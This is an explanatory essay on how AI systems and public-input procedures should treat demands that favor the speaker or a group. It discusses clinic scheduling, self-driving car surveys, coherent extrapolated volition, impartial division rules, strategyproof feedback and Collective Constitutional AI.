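Ana's salary request relies on the rule that everyone may have an assistant argue for them. The rule names no particular person and lets her employer use an assistant too, so it would still be acceptable if they swapped roles. It allows hard bargaining but not inventing a rival job offer, since Ana wouldn't accept similar lies from her employer's assistant. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest a further limit: a personal agent should not be able to do others severe or permanent harm, or prevent other people's agents from achieving their goals. Taken literally, the second part is too strict. If Ana and Ben apply for the same promotion, the assistant that succeeds prevents the other from achieving its goal, so this part makes more sense as a ban on sabotage.

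A national health service might receive the demand "put residents first". Every country's service can follow this rule at once, each looking after its own residents first, whereas a single queue could not put every group first. This is Goodin's division of labor, so the demand is weaker against someone who has no working health service at home. It also doesn't justify making a visitor with a heart attack wait behind a resident with a sore knee, because few residents would accept that rule when they travel. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests that people accept the decisions of public health officials they never elected because democratic institutions oversee the officials, who can also give reasons that people can contest. A visitor has no vote, so her acceptance has to rest more on those reasons.

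A general-purpose chatbot acts for one user at a time, but its defaults affect people everywhere. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which nobody using the model can override, from defaults, which they can. Objectivity is a default that takes an explicit instruction to change, so a user can ask for a speech that takes her country's side in a fishing dispute. Asking the company to make her country's side the default is different because it would affect other users, as in the case of one faith's answers. A discount should apply to her demand about the default but not to requests in her own conversation, unless she uses that conversation to do something to other people, such as flooding a public consultation with fake comments.

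### Lawyers and judges

Courts divide the work in a similar way. A lawyer argues for one side and would betray her client by telling the judge that the other side deserved to win, while a judge has to hear both sides and favor neither. The lawyer's partiality is defensible because the rules treat both sides alike. Each side has a lawyer, neither lawyer may lie to the court, and an impartial judge decides. A person could accept these rules without knowing which side she would be on.

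Ana's assistant resembles the lawyer, while the clinic system resembles the judge. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* observes, AI systems are increasingly taking on adjudicating roles, and in those roles they should not have the loyalty that suits an assistant. A salary negotiation has no judge, but either side can walk away, which partly substitutes for one.

The case for letting a lawyer favor one client weakens when only one side has a lawyer. In the United States, a defendant facing prison has a right to a lawyer, but a tenant facing eviction usually does not. Being allowed to hire one does little for a tenant who can't afford it. Gabriel and Keeling worry that people with AI assistants may similarly outcompete people without them for jobs and public services.

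Suppose the clinic gives each canceled appointment to whoever replies first. In Hill, 45 residents have assistants that watch for cancellations day and night, but in Valley only 10 do. If each of these assistants has an equal chance of replying first, Hill will get 45 of every 55 canceled appointments, or about 82 percent, although it has 60 percent of the town's people. Discounting group-favoring demands would not change this, because nobody has asked the clinic to put Hill first.

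The clinic could offer each cancellation to the waiting patient in the most pain, so that responding fastest no longer gave anyone an advantage. This would be simpler than making assistants less loyal to their users. A less loyal assistant would have to guess which other patients needed the appointment more than Ana, and a rival company could sell one that considered only its own user. Allocating by need works wherever an impartial system makes the final decision.

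Nobody can make that correction in a salary negotiation. If the employer has a fixed sum for raises, a better assistant for Ana means less money for Ben, and both may end up paying for ever better assistants without changing how they split the money. Giving everyone a decent assistant would help, as public defenders do, but people who can buy an excellent one would still have an advantage. Ana does nothing wrong by using hers. But when the assistants are very unequal, the fact that everyone is allowed to have one is a weaker justification for the outcome, and the people who set the rules of the competition have more reason to limit how much the winners gain.

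### What people want from a self-driving car

A self-driving car serves its passengers but can kill people outside it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan studied what people want such cars to do when at least one death is unavoidable. They ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents.

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The median answer on how to program cars was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize deaths). In a second survey, of 451 people, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people the car could save.

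Answers changed when the researchers asked about buying a car. In a survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to rate sacrificing the passengers as moral, but on a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy.

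The rule "Each car protects its own passengers" is universal in form, and every car can follow it at once. But someone who wants her own car to protect her and everyone else's cars to sacrifice their passengers when that saves more lives is a free-rider in Rawls's sense. A manufacturer that learned people's values from their purchases would build cars for free-riders, while one that learned from their moral judgments would build cars that minimize deaths. People's answers about which car they would buy reflect their interest in surviving, not their views on how cars in general should treat passengers and pedestrians.

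Participants disliked the idea of a government requiring every self-driving car to minimize deaths. Among 376 people, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore cause more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would cut a region's road deaths from 100 a year to 10, and the regulation would save one more life a year. If the regulation delayed the cars by one year, 90 more people would die, and it would take 90 years to save as many.

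Overriding people's self-favoring choices can backfire when they are free to refuse the product. The only clinic in a town has less of this problem because its patients have nowhere else to go.

These were hypothetical choices by online workers about cars that hardly anyone had ridden in. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars (2021)* reads the surveys more hopefully, noting that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimizes deaths, and that average occupancy is well below 1.5 people per car. That makes the conflict over buying milder than the family scenarios suggest. The findings offer less hope for regulation, since average support for it stayed below the midpoint even when people imagined that they alone would die to save ten pedestrians. In a virtual driving study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by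 Utilitarianism (2017)*, people's choices largely followed the rule of least overall harm. This fits the moral ratings, but choosing a lane in a simulator differs from choosing a car for one's family.

### Why builders should not favor themselves

The builders of a system that affects everyone could favor themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early proposal for what to do with a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated wish is for box B. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might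 offset a weak, confused preference of 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote.

Under this proposal, a Hill resident's demand loses its force if she would drop it after learning more about Valley. Nobody has to ask her about swapping roles, but the AI has to predict correctly whether she would change her mind. Carl, for his part, might keep revering the founders no matter how much he learned.

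Yudkowsky gives several reasons why the builders should get no extra weight. One is that they are ordinary people who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Another uses the example of Dennis, who thinks fairness means that he should own the world. Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it, then ask what general policy the adviser recommends. If Dennis can't name himself, the best he can do is advise the builders to ignore people who make claims like his.

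A third reason comes from imagining that enemies build the AI. Yudkowsky describes cautious al-Qaeda programmers who wonder what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew if he were building it instead. Telling him to "implement the Qur'an" would be useless, since he would never do it. They have to find advice he could accept, and then they should follow it themselves. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give them. He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who builds the AI first.

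A rule that names no one can still be worded to favor a particular person or group, as the altitude rule was. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his imaginary programmers would want to extrapolate people's volition far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam, which they expect would happen. Each side may accept the procedure because it expects to win. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, acknowledges that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

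That account also considers what to do if 90 percent of people, even after extrapolation, would want a world where they could own artificial beings as slaves. It suggests these steps:

1. Extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive.
2. Extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and let them approve or reject the result without editing it.
3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of people's decision-making would ignore others' wishes and welfare if those parts had unchecked power.
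4. Let the contributors approve or reject the new result, and shut the AI down if they reject it.

Step 3 reduces the influence of people who fail a role swap. If someone objects to this, the builders can answer that she would have done the same to them. But steps 2 and 4 give the builders a veto that nobody else has. A veto is less dangerous than a larger vote, because the builders can't use it to make the AI enrich them. It still gives them power if they get to decide what happens after a shutdown.

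The choice of whom to include also mixes reasons of fairness with reasons of power. Arbital would include young children and uncontacted tribes because ignoring powerless people would be unfair. It would leave out other mammals, partly because humans will protect them if that turns out to be right, and partly because animals can't protest or withdraw their support. Rawls would reject the reason about protest and support because it rests on a lack of power. A commenter on the page argues that equal votes are an odd choice if the aim is to prevent conflict, since they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who could start one. The commenter is right that peace and fairness can require different weights, and equal votes are easier to defend as fair than as a way to keep powerful people content.

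### Principles that the affected people could accept

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that an AI's principles should come from a fair process rather than from a prediction of what an idealized humanity would want. They argue that telling an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and fails to justify the system's behavior to the people it affects, who hold different values. On their view, a Valley patient who loses an appointment is owed a justification other than that Hill's residents wanted it.

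Some evidence suggests that the way people choose principles for an AI affects which ones they choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose principles requiring an AI to prioritize the worst-off, and more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. Concern for fairness, rather than politics or attitudes to risk, drove the difference.

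A fair process takes time, and a system can't convene everyone for each decision. Levine and colleagues therefore propose resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI approximates the agreement that the affected parties would reach and puts more effort into harder cases. It might follow an existing rule in a routine case, imagine everyone acting the same way in another, and simulate a negotiation in an unusual one. The most important cases would go to actual people. One way to define the ideal agreement is to choose the arrangement $x$ that maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

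$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much person $i$ gains compared with no agreement. The AI then picks the method with the best expected product after subtracting the cost of using it.

This formula never selects "put Hill first" if the alternative is no clinic, because Valley's residents gain nothing and a single zero makes the product zero. But the result depends on what happens without an agreement. If a majority vote would otherwise give Hill all ten appointments, every appointment for Valley is a loss for Hill, and no agreement benefits both. Arbital describes a more extreme case where bargaining starts from a lottery to choose a dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The lottery's expected value for everyone else is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, so they would do better to let the 1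 percent control everything in return for not creating hell.

Maximizing the product also takes no account of how much each person needs the good. Suppose the last appointment is worth 3 units to Ana and 8 to Ben, and the clinic can give Ana a chance $p$ of getting it. The product is $3p \times 8(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half, so the formula leads to a coin flip. The result would be the same if the appointment were worth 80 units to Ben. Levine and colleagues offer equal weights on everyone's welfare as a reasonable default when negotiating is impractical. For a clinic, this approximation is better than the ideal because it gives the appointment to Ben.

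The researchers tested the general approach by prompting four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved, and in the other half it would give a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. Simulated bargaining almost always matched the researchers' own answers but used the most text. Following rules used little text but often failed when an exception would have benefited everyone. Letting the model choose its method fell in between. The difficult cases all allowed an outcome that was good for everybody, which a clinic queue does not.

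Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, propose a version centered on impartial deliberation, which would reduce the influence of bargaining power. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, go further by restricting the reasons people may give. They designed their framework for a home assistant shared by several people, and based it on Scanlon's idea that an act is permissible if it follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. A person may object only on their own behalf, and only with a reason that anyone in the same position could give. The system compares objections in pairs and never adds them up.

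At the clinic, this framework would exclude "because I'm Ana" as a reason, and 60 mild wishes in Hill could not outweigh one Valley patient's agony. It avoids the difficulty that Chang found in adding up satisfactions. But in the self-driving car case, each of the ten pedestrians has the same objection to dying as the passenger, so the framework gives no reason to save the ten rather than the passenger unless it uses the number of people to break ties.

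### When one group builds a system that affects outsiders

Many systems fall between Ana's assistant and an AI for all of humanity. Suppose Hill's residents pay for a second clinic with its own AI system, while the town clinic stays open to everyone. Hill's residents may reasonably put themselves first at the new clinic, since Valley is no worse off than before. Now suppose the new system recruits the district's only doctor, who used to spend three days a week on Hill's patients and two on Valley's. Valley is then worse off, because the doctor spends all five days on Hill's patients.

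Hill's residents paid for the system, so they have a claim to what it adds, but not to the two days of care that Valley already had. "Put Hill first" therefore deserves weight when the system schedules appointments at the new clinic, and much less when it decides whether to hire the doctor away from Valley. Similarly, a national health service can put residents first on its surgical waiting list, but it needs a better justification if its system fills vacancies by recruiting nurses from countries with too few of them.

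The doctor may work wherever she likes, and nobody should force her to stay in Valley. But her freedom to accept Hill's offer doesn't settle whether Hill's system should make it without considering the patients she would leave. The system could offer her three days, or Hill could help pay for a replacement.

The same distinction applies to a company whose model affects people worldwide. Its investors can fairly expect to profit from a product that people choose to use, but not to impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Gabriel and Keeling list favoring the developer at society's expense as one way an AI system can be misaligned.

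How much control outsiders should have is harder to settle. If Valley's residents had equal votes on everything at Hill's clinic, they could help decide its opening hours without paying for it. But if they had no say, only Hill's residents would judge whether recruiting the doctor was fair to Valley. A reasonable division would let Hill's residents decide what affects only them, count Valley's interests in full wherever the system could leave Valley worse off, and let Valley's residents challenge those decisions before someone from neither neighborhood.

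## Procedures that limit self-favoring, and what public-input exercises have done

If the town appoints someone to decide which demands to discount, Hill and Valley will both have reason to distrust that person. Some procedures avoid this by limiting what a self-favoring demand can achieve, so nobody has to judge the speaker's motives. Moulin (2010) observes that selfish interest corrupts people's reports of their opinions. He proposes asking people only for opinions, and ensuring that no answer affects the interests of the person giving it. For example, Ana could say who in the waiting room most needs a doctor, as long as her answer couldn't change her own place in the queue.

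### Dividing money without a say in one's own share

de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, consider people who have to share a sum of money and disagree about what each of them deserves. They might be partners splitting a year's profit or families splitting relief money after a disaster. Each person compares only the others, for example by saying that one colleague deserves twice as much as another. The rule for combining these reports has to be impartial, meaning that nobody's report affects their own share. It also has to be consensual, meaning that if one division fits everybody's reports, the rule selects it.

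For three people, exactly one rule meets both conditions. Let $r^k_{ij}$ be how many times as much person $i$ deserves as person $j$, in the opinion of person $k$. The first person's share is

$$f_1 = \frac{1}{1 + r^2_{31} + r^3_{21}}$$

and the other two shares have the same form. The first person's own report appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl repair the clinic, and the town pays them $600 to share. Ana says Ben deserves twice as much as Carl, Ben says Ana deserves three times as much as Carl, and Carl says Ana deserves one and a half times as much as Ben. Ana's share is then 1 divided by 1 + 1/3 + 2/3, or one half, where 1/3 and 2/3 are Carl's and Ben's shares relative to hers. The same calculation gives Ben a third and Carl a sixth. They receive $300, $200 and $100, which matches all three reports.

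Now suppose Ana belittles Ben's work to gain more, saying that he and Carl deserve the same. She still receives $300. Ben's payment falls to about $171, Carl's rises to $120, and about $9 goes unpaid. de Clippel and colleagues prove that this rule always leaves some money unpaid when three people's reports conflict. A town could instead pay out everything, but Knoblauch (2008) showed that any impartial rule that divides the whole sum among three people will sometimes underpay one of them by at least a third of the total, even when their reports agree perfectly.

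With four or more people, de Clippel and colleagues' method can pay out the full amount. It splits the money into as many equal parts as there are people. For each part, it sets one person aside, pays the others by a formula like the one above, and gives the remainder to the person set aside. The formula ignores that person's opinion because she could otherwise increase the remainder by disagreeing with the others.

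### Groups whose members favor one another

Nobody can put themselves first under these rules, because nobody reports on themselves. But de Clippel and colleagues guarantee honest reports only from people who care about nothing except their own share. If Ana is a friend of Carl's, she can say that he deserves ten times as much as Ben. This raises Carl's payment from $100 to about $146 and lowers Ben's from $200 to $48, while Ana still gets $300.

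Larger groups can do much better for themselves. Suppose the town has $64,000 to share among its 100 residents, and for each pair of people the rule uses the median of everyone else's comparisons, which is one of the versions that de Clippel and colleagues allow. If everybody regards everybody else as equally deserving, each resident gets $640. Now suppose each resident says that people in their own neighborhood deserve ten times as much as people in the other one. Hill has the majority, so the median comparison always favors Hill, and the shares are

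$$\text{Hill: } \frac{1}{1 + 59 + 40 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{64} \qquad \text{Valley: } \frac{1}{1 + 39 + 60 \times 10} = \frac{1}{640}$$

Each Hill resident receives $1,000 and each Valley resident $100. Hill residents are 60 percent of the people and receive 94 percent of the money, although no one has asked for anything for themselves.

### Choosing one winner

An appointment can't be divided, so the clinic might instead ask people to nominate whoever needs it most. Ordinary voting gives them a reason to be dishonest. If Ana and Ben are tied and one of Ben's nominations came from Ana, she can win by nominating somebody else. An impartial selection rule prevents this by making each person's chance of winning independent of their own nomination.

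Such rules have weaknesses. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) describes a 2013 result by Holzman and Moulin. Each person nominates one other person, and the rule must always pick one winner without using chance. No impartial rule of this kind can guarantee both that someone nominated by everyone else will win and that someone with no nominations will lose. Moulin also lists four requirements for choosing a winner among peers, including that everyone's vote sometimes matters and that an extra vote never makes a winner lose. No rule meets all four in a group of four or fewer, but some rule does in any larger group.

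*Sum of Us* (Noga Alon and colleagues, 2009) examines how close an impartial rule can come to picking the person with the most nominations. An impartial rule that doesn't use chance can't guarantee that the winner has any nominations at all. With chance, the clinic could randomly split the people in the waiting room into two halves, count only nominations that cross between the halves, and flip a coin between the leaders of each half. The winner would then have, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most nominated person. A later method, which puts people in random order and counts nominations as it moves along the line, raises this guarantee to a half.

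No impartial rule can guarantee more than a half if people may decline to nominate anyone. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two candidates and they nominate each other. At least one of them, say Ana, has at most a 50 percent chance of winning. If Ana withdraws her nomination of Ben, her own chance must stay the same. She is now the only person with a nomination, yet she still wins at most half the time.

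The clinic can avoid much of this trouble if it doesn't have to pick a winner. It could give the appointment to anyone whom more than half of the others nominate, and otherwise offer it to the next person in the queue. Nobody could then win by withholding support from a rival.

### What people do when they judge their peers

People do hurt competitors when they have the chance. Olckers and Walsh describe a workplace study in which employees gave lower grades to coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion and generous grades to coworkers who weren't. In a laboratory experiment, students addressed and sealed letters, then counted and rated one another's work. When a bonus depended on these reports, they undercounted their peers' letters and marked down the quality. They relied more on marking down quality, which is harder to expose than a false count.

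People also favor their friends. When Hussam and colleagues asked entrepreneurs in India to rank their peers, they tended to move friends and relatives up, especially when the rankings could affect who received a business grant. Academic reviewers have formed rings whose members praise one another's papers. An impartial rule can't stop either practice, because the person who lies isn't directly trying to improve her own result.

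One remedy is to stop people from judging anyone they are close to, just as conferences bar reviewers from judging their coauthors' papers. The clinic could fix each neighborhood's number of appointments in advance, then let Hill's residents rank only Valley's patients and Valley's residents rank only Hill's, so that loyalty to Hill would no longer help anybody in Hill. But people usually know their own neighbors best, so the clinic would lose the best information about who is in pain. Someone would also still have to decide how many appointments each neighborhood gets, which is what the demand "put Hill first" is about.

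Another remedy is to check some of the reports. A nurse could examine a few patients, and the clinic could stop consulting anyone whose description was badly wrong. This works equally well against selfishness and group loyalty, because the nurse can spot an error without knowing whom it helped. But the nurse can check only factual claims, such as whether Ben is in agony, and not whether Hill deserves priority.

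### The price of preventing exaggeration

Residents can also exaggerate when they rate an AI system's answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that under existing training methods, one rater who misreports strategically can pull a model arbitrarily far from what would serve all the raters best. They also prove that any fully strategyproof method, which removes the incentive to misreport, achieves in the worst case only $1/k$ of the total benefit of the best possible model, where $k$ is the number of raters.

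For the town's 100 residents, that is one hundredth. Picking a resident at random and doing what she wants guarantees this much, because each resident has a 1 percent chance of getting their favorite result. So in the worst case, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than choosing a dictator by lottery. Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a compromise based on medians that removes most of the incentive to misreport. If the feedback covers enough of what the model might do, the method's results approach the best possible ones as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

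Taking the median discourages exaggeration because an extreme answer has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side. Suppose residents say how many of the ten weekly appointments should go to Hill, and the clinic takes the average. A Hill resident who thinks seven is right can pull the average up by answering ten. If the clinic takes the median instead, and the median is below seven, answering ten has the same effect as answering seven.

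However, the median can handle sincere favoritism worse than the average does. If all 60 Hill residents want Hill to get all ten appointments and all 40 Valley residents want it to get none, the average gives Hill six and leaves four for Valley, while the median gives Hill all ten. A designer who worries mainly about lying would choose the median, which would give the majority every appointment in a town divided like this one.

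### Keeping what every group supports

Developers who consult the public have mostly relied on a different protection, which is to keep only the statements that every major group supports. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on one another's statements through Polis, an online platform for public consultations. Huang and colleagues scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the estimated chances that a random member of each opinion group $g$ would agree with it:

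$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The group-aware consensus (GAC) score multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups. It runs from 0, when at least one group has nobody who agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees. High agreement in one group therefore can't make up for strong opposition in another. The exercise had two opinion groups and ended up with a cutoff of 0.723, which a statement could meet with about 85 percent agreement in each group, or with unanimous agreement in one and 72 percent in the other.

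Suppose Hill and Valley are the two groups, and the clinic's residents vote as follows:

| Statement | Hill agrees | Valley agrees | Whole town agrees | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put Hill first" | 95% | 5% | 59% | 0.05 | No |
| "Put Valley first, because its clinic was closed to pay for Hill's" | 30% | 90% | 54% | 0.27 | No |
| "Any neighborhood that loses its clinic to pay for another's should keep as many appointments as it had" | 78% | 95% | 85% | 0.74 | Yes |
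| "Put those in most pain first" | 86% | 90% | 88% | 0.77 | Yes |

In a simple majority vote, all four statements would pass, although the first two contradict each other. Requiring cross-group agreement removes both. Valley's claim passes only in its restated form, and only because 78 percent of Hill's residents agreed to a rule that leaves them with fewer appointments. If 70 percent had agreed, the restated rule would have failed too.

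The protection also depends on how the designer finds the groups. Polis clusters people by how they voted, so the groups need not match neighborhoods, religions or races. In a town with 95 people in Hill and 5 in Valley, where residents disagree mostly about privacy, the two clusters might be people who worry about privacy and people who don't, each with the same mix of neighborhoods. If 95 percent of Hill and 5 percent of Valley support "put Hill first", about 90 percent of each cluster will agree with it. The score will be 0.82, and the demand will pass easily. The smallest minorities, which need protection most, are also the most likely to be grouped into a larger cluster.

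Adding groups makes the test stricter even if opinions stay the same. A statement with 85 percent support in each group scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five. Reusing a cutoff in a consultation with a different number of groups therefore changes how much agreement it requires.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls's veil of ignorance can also serve as a procedure. In five studies, Weidinger and colleagues found that people who don't know their own position are more likely to favor the worst-off. They used an online game in which each participant joined a group with three computer-controlled players, and everyone cut down trees to gather wood. Some players had dense fields of trees, while others had sparse ones. The participant chose the principle that the group's one AI assistant would follow. The assistant would either raise the group's total harvest, mostly by helping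 in the dense fields, or help the players with the sparse fields.

Neither principle names anyone, so both would pass a test for names or pronouns. But a participant who knows she has a dense field can favor herself by choosing the principle about the total harvest, much as a Hill resident can by proposing the altitude rule. She can't do this if she chooses before learning which field she has, so the veil works against rigged descriptions without anyone having to detect them.

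The method is harder to apply in the town because residents already know where they live. The clinic could ask them about two unnamed neighborhoods, A and B, and tell them to assume an equal chance of living in either. Few would then support "Put A first." Mentioning the closure of B's clinic would let people consider Valley's claim on its merits, but residents might recognize the real neighborhoods. Whoever wrote the description would have a lot of power, since leaving out the closure would eliminate Valley's claim before anyone could judge it. The choice was also easier in the game than it would be in the town, because participants had only two principles to choose from and no neighbors to protect.

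### What 1,002 Americans asked for

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, ran Collective Constitutional AI in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. They recruited participants to match the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but accepted only people with some familiarity with generative AI. The organizers provided 21 example statements to start. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per participant.

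Moderators then removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated, nonsensical or impossible to implement, which left 275. One removed statement read, in part, "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". It singles out a group for worse treatment, but Huang and colleagues don't say that this is why it was removed. They present the removal as a judgment call that reasonable people might dispute. A likely reason is that the demand was impossible to implement, since a chatbot's written principles can't control who gets an account. The moderators removed another statement, "The AI should report illegal activity", because it required more than a change to those principles.

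A role swap might not have excluded the demand either, because its author could sincerely accept losing access if she were convicted of a crime. It would have been harder to decide whether a criminal record is relevant to using a chatbot. A conviction for online fraud might be relevant, but one for drunk driving surely isn't.

The organizers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own set of principles, which contained 95. The cutoff of 0.723 resulted from this choice and has no other justification. The median statement scored 0.70, so many of the rejected statements were close to the cutoff. They also merged statements that repeated the same idea, so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just by appearing more often. In the clinic's consultation, merging would stop 50 Hill residents from multiplying their influence by all submitting "put Hill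 first".

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* contains 75 principles, none of which calls for the model to favor the person who wrote it or to put one group ahead of another. The closest calls for answers that disabled people can easily use and that show an understanding of their needs. It names a group, but it is based on a need that anyone might come to have. Huang and colleagues found that the model they trained on the public principles showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which they suggest may be due to this principle.

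Several of the principles do favor humans, a group that includes every participant. They call for responses that contribute to "the good of humans" and that act as "humanity's helpers". No principle mentions animals. This illustrates a general limit of cross-group agreement, which can't protect anyone outside the groups that vote.

The strongest demands on behalf of particular groups came from the organizers. One of their 21 starting statements asked the AI to prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, and another asked it to "rectify historical injustices". Neither is among the 75 principles, presumably because both scored below the cutoff. The second is the closest thing in the exercise to Valley's claim, but it was much vaguer and named no particular wrong.

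Huang and colleagues give other examples of statements that failed. A statement that AI should not use the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion had too little support overall, as did one that AI should be an ordained minister. Two more, both from the organizers' own list, failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One would put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other would put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

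### Later exercises

In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses by their own preferences, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. The company then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the document that governs its chatbots. People agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

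The 80 percent figure is of little use for detecting favoritism, because a participant who prefers an answer because it flatters her country may submit the same ranking as one who prefers it because it is accurate. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which may have influenced how it applied the document.

The company's next steps would have filtered out most group demands anyway. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for future research. If people of one faith had asked for their own doctrine as the default, their request would probably have been left with those disagreements. Employees and a reasoning model turned the shared preferences into proposed changes. After internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility.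 It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The written instructions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied gave 1,500 people more freedom to say what they wanted. The researchers sorted the answers into about 50 categories of values, none of which covers favoring the speaker or a named group. The category "Loyal" has two entries. By contrast, 173 people asked for equality or social justice, and 265 opposed an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. Those who complained of bias often objected to a particular side, such as a "woke/liberal" viewpoint or a "white male eurocentric" one, but they asked for neutrality.

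A request for neutrality may reflect a preference for fairness, or it may be what Elster calls an "impartial equivalent", in which people pursue an interest by appealing to a general principle. Someone on the right who thinks the model leans left will expect a neutral model to be closer to his own views. A short written answer can't show whether he would still want neutrality if the model leaned right.

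Some participants made personal requests. One wanted answers to match their religious viewpoints, and another wanted the AI to use "Gen Z lingo". The researchers counted these under customization, along with requests that the AI adapt to each user or situation, so their count can't be used to distinguish people who want a setting for themselves from people who want it for everybody.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* asked the public which AI risks mattered most, and OpenAI committed to listening to the results. It published the most and least popular statements, but its questions were about dangers, not whose interests should come first. In 2026, Bell and colleagues also gathered principles and criteria from the public, as did the *CoVal* team.

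None of these teams has published a count of demands that favor the speaker or a named group, so we don't know how common they are. The public material suggests that they are rare, but the way the organizers asked for input partly explains this. All 21 example statements in Collective Constitutional AI described how "the AI" should behave, which encouraged participants to write general rules. People also have less reason to ask a chatbot for priority when a good answer for one user takes nothing from another. A consultation about clinic appointments, school places or public housing would probably attract many more such demands.

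A proper count would need to start from the original submissions, because moderation removed about three quarters of those in Collective Constitutional AI. At least two people should sort the statements independently, since such judgments are difficult. When two people sorted the same sample for Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, their agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

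### Hill's demand and Valley's claim under each procedure

The procedures differ most in how they handle a group's demand that has a good reason behind it:

| Procedure | "Put me first" | "Put Hill first" | Valley's claim about its closed clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial division or selection | Has no effect | Can succeed if Hill's residents favor one another | Depends on whether Hill's residents take the closure into account |
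| Median of all answers | Counts as one answer among 100 | Succeeds if Hill's majority supports it | Fails if Hill's majority opposes it |
| Cross-group agreement | Fails | Fails if Valley forms its own opinion group | Fails unless most of Hill agrees |
| Veil of ignorance | Fails | Fails | Can succeed if people learn about the closure |

Cross-group agreement is the most practical of these for a large consultation, and it reliably stops a majority from voting to put itself first when the minority is big enough to form its own group. Its main fault is that the score records only that one group disagreed, so a refusal to share counts the same as a refusal to be exploited. Valley's residents reject "put Hill first" because they would lose care for no good reason, while Hill's residents may reject Valley's claim because they would have to give back what they gained at Valley's expense.

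When both demands fail, the clinic keeps its old rule. If that rule gives appointments to whoever arrives first, and Valley's patients need two buses to get there, the deadlock favors Hill. A procedure that requires agreement to change anything protects the current arrangement, and so it protects whoever benefits from an earlier injustice. The tribes in Washington State won their share of the salmon from a federal judge, and they would probably have lost if they had needed 72 percent of the state's other fishers to agree.

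The town could reduce this problem by separating claims about past losses from the general vote. Residents would choose future rules, such as ranking patients by pain, through cross-group agreement. Valley would take its claim to a panel from outside the town, which would check the budget records and ask Hill's residents whether they would accept the restated rule if their own clinic had closed. These procedures were supposed to make judging reasons unnecessary, and the panel would still have to do it, but only for the few demands that come with evidence.

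## How current models respond to "my group first" requests

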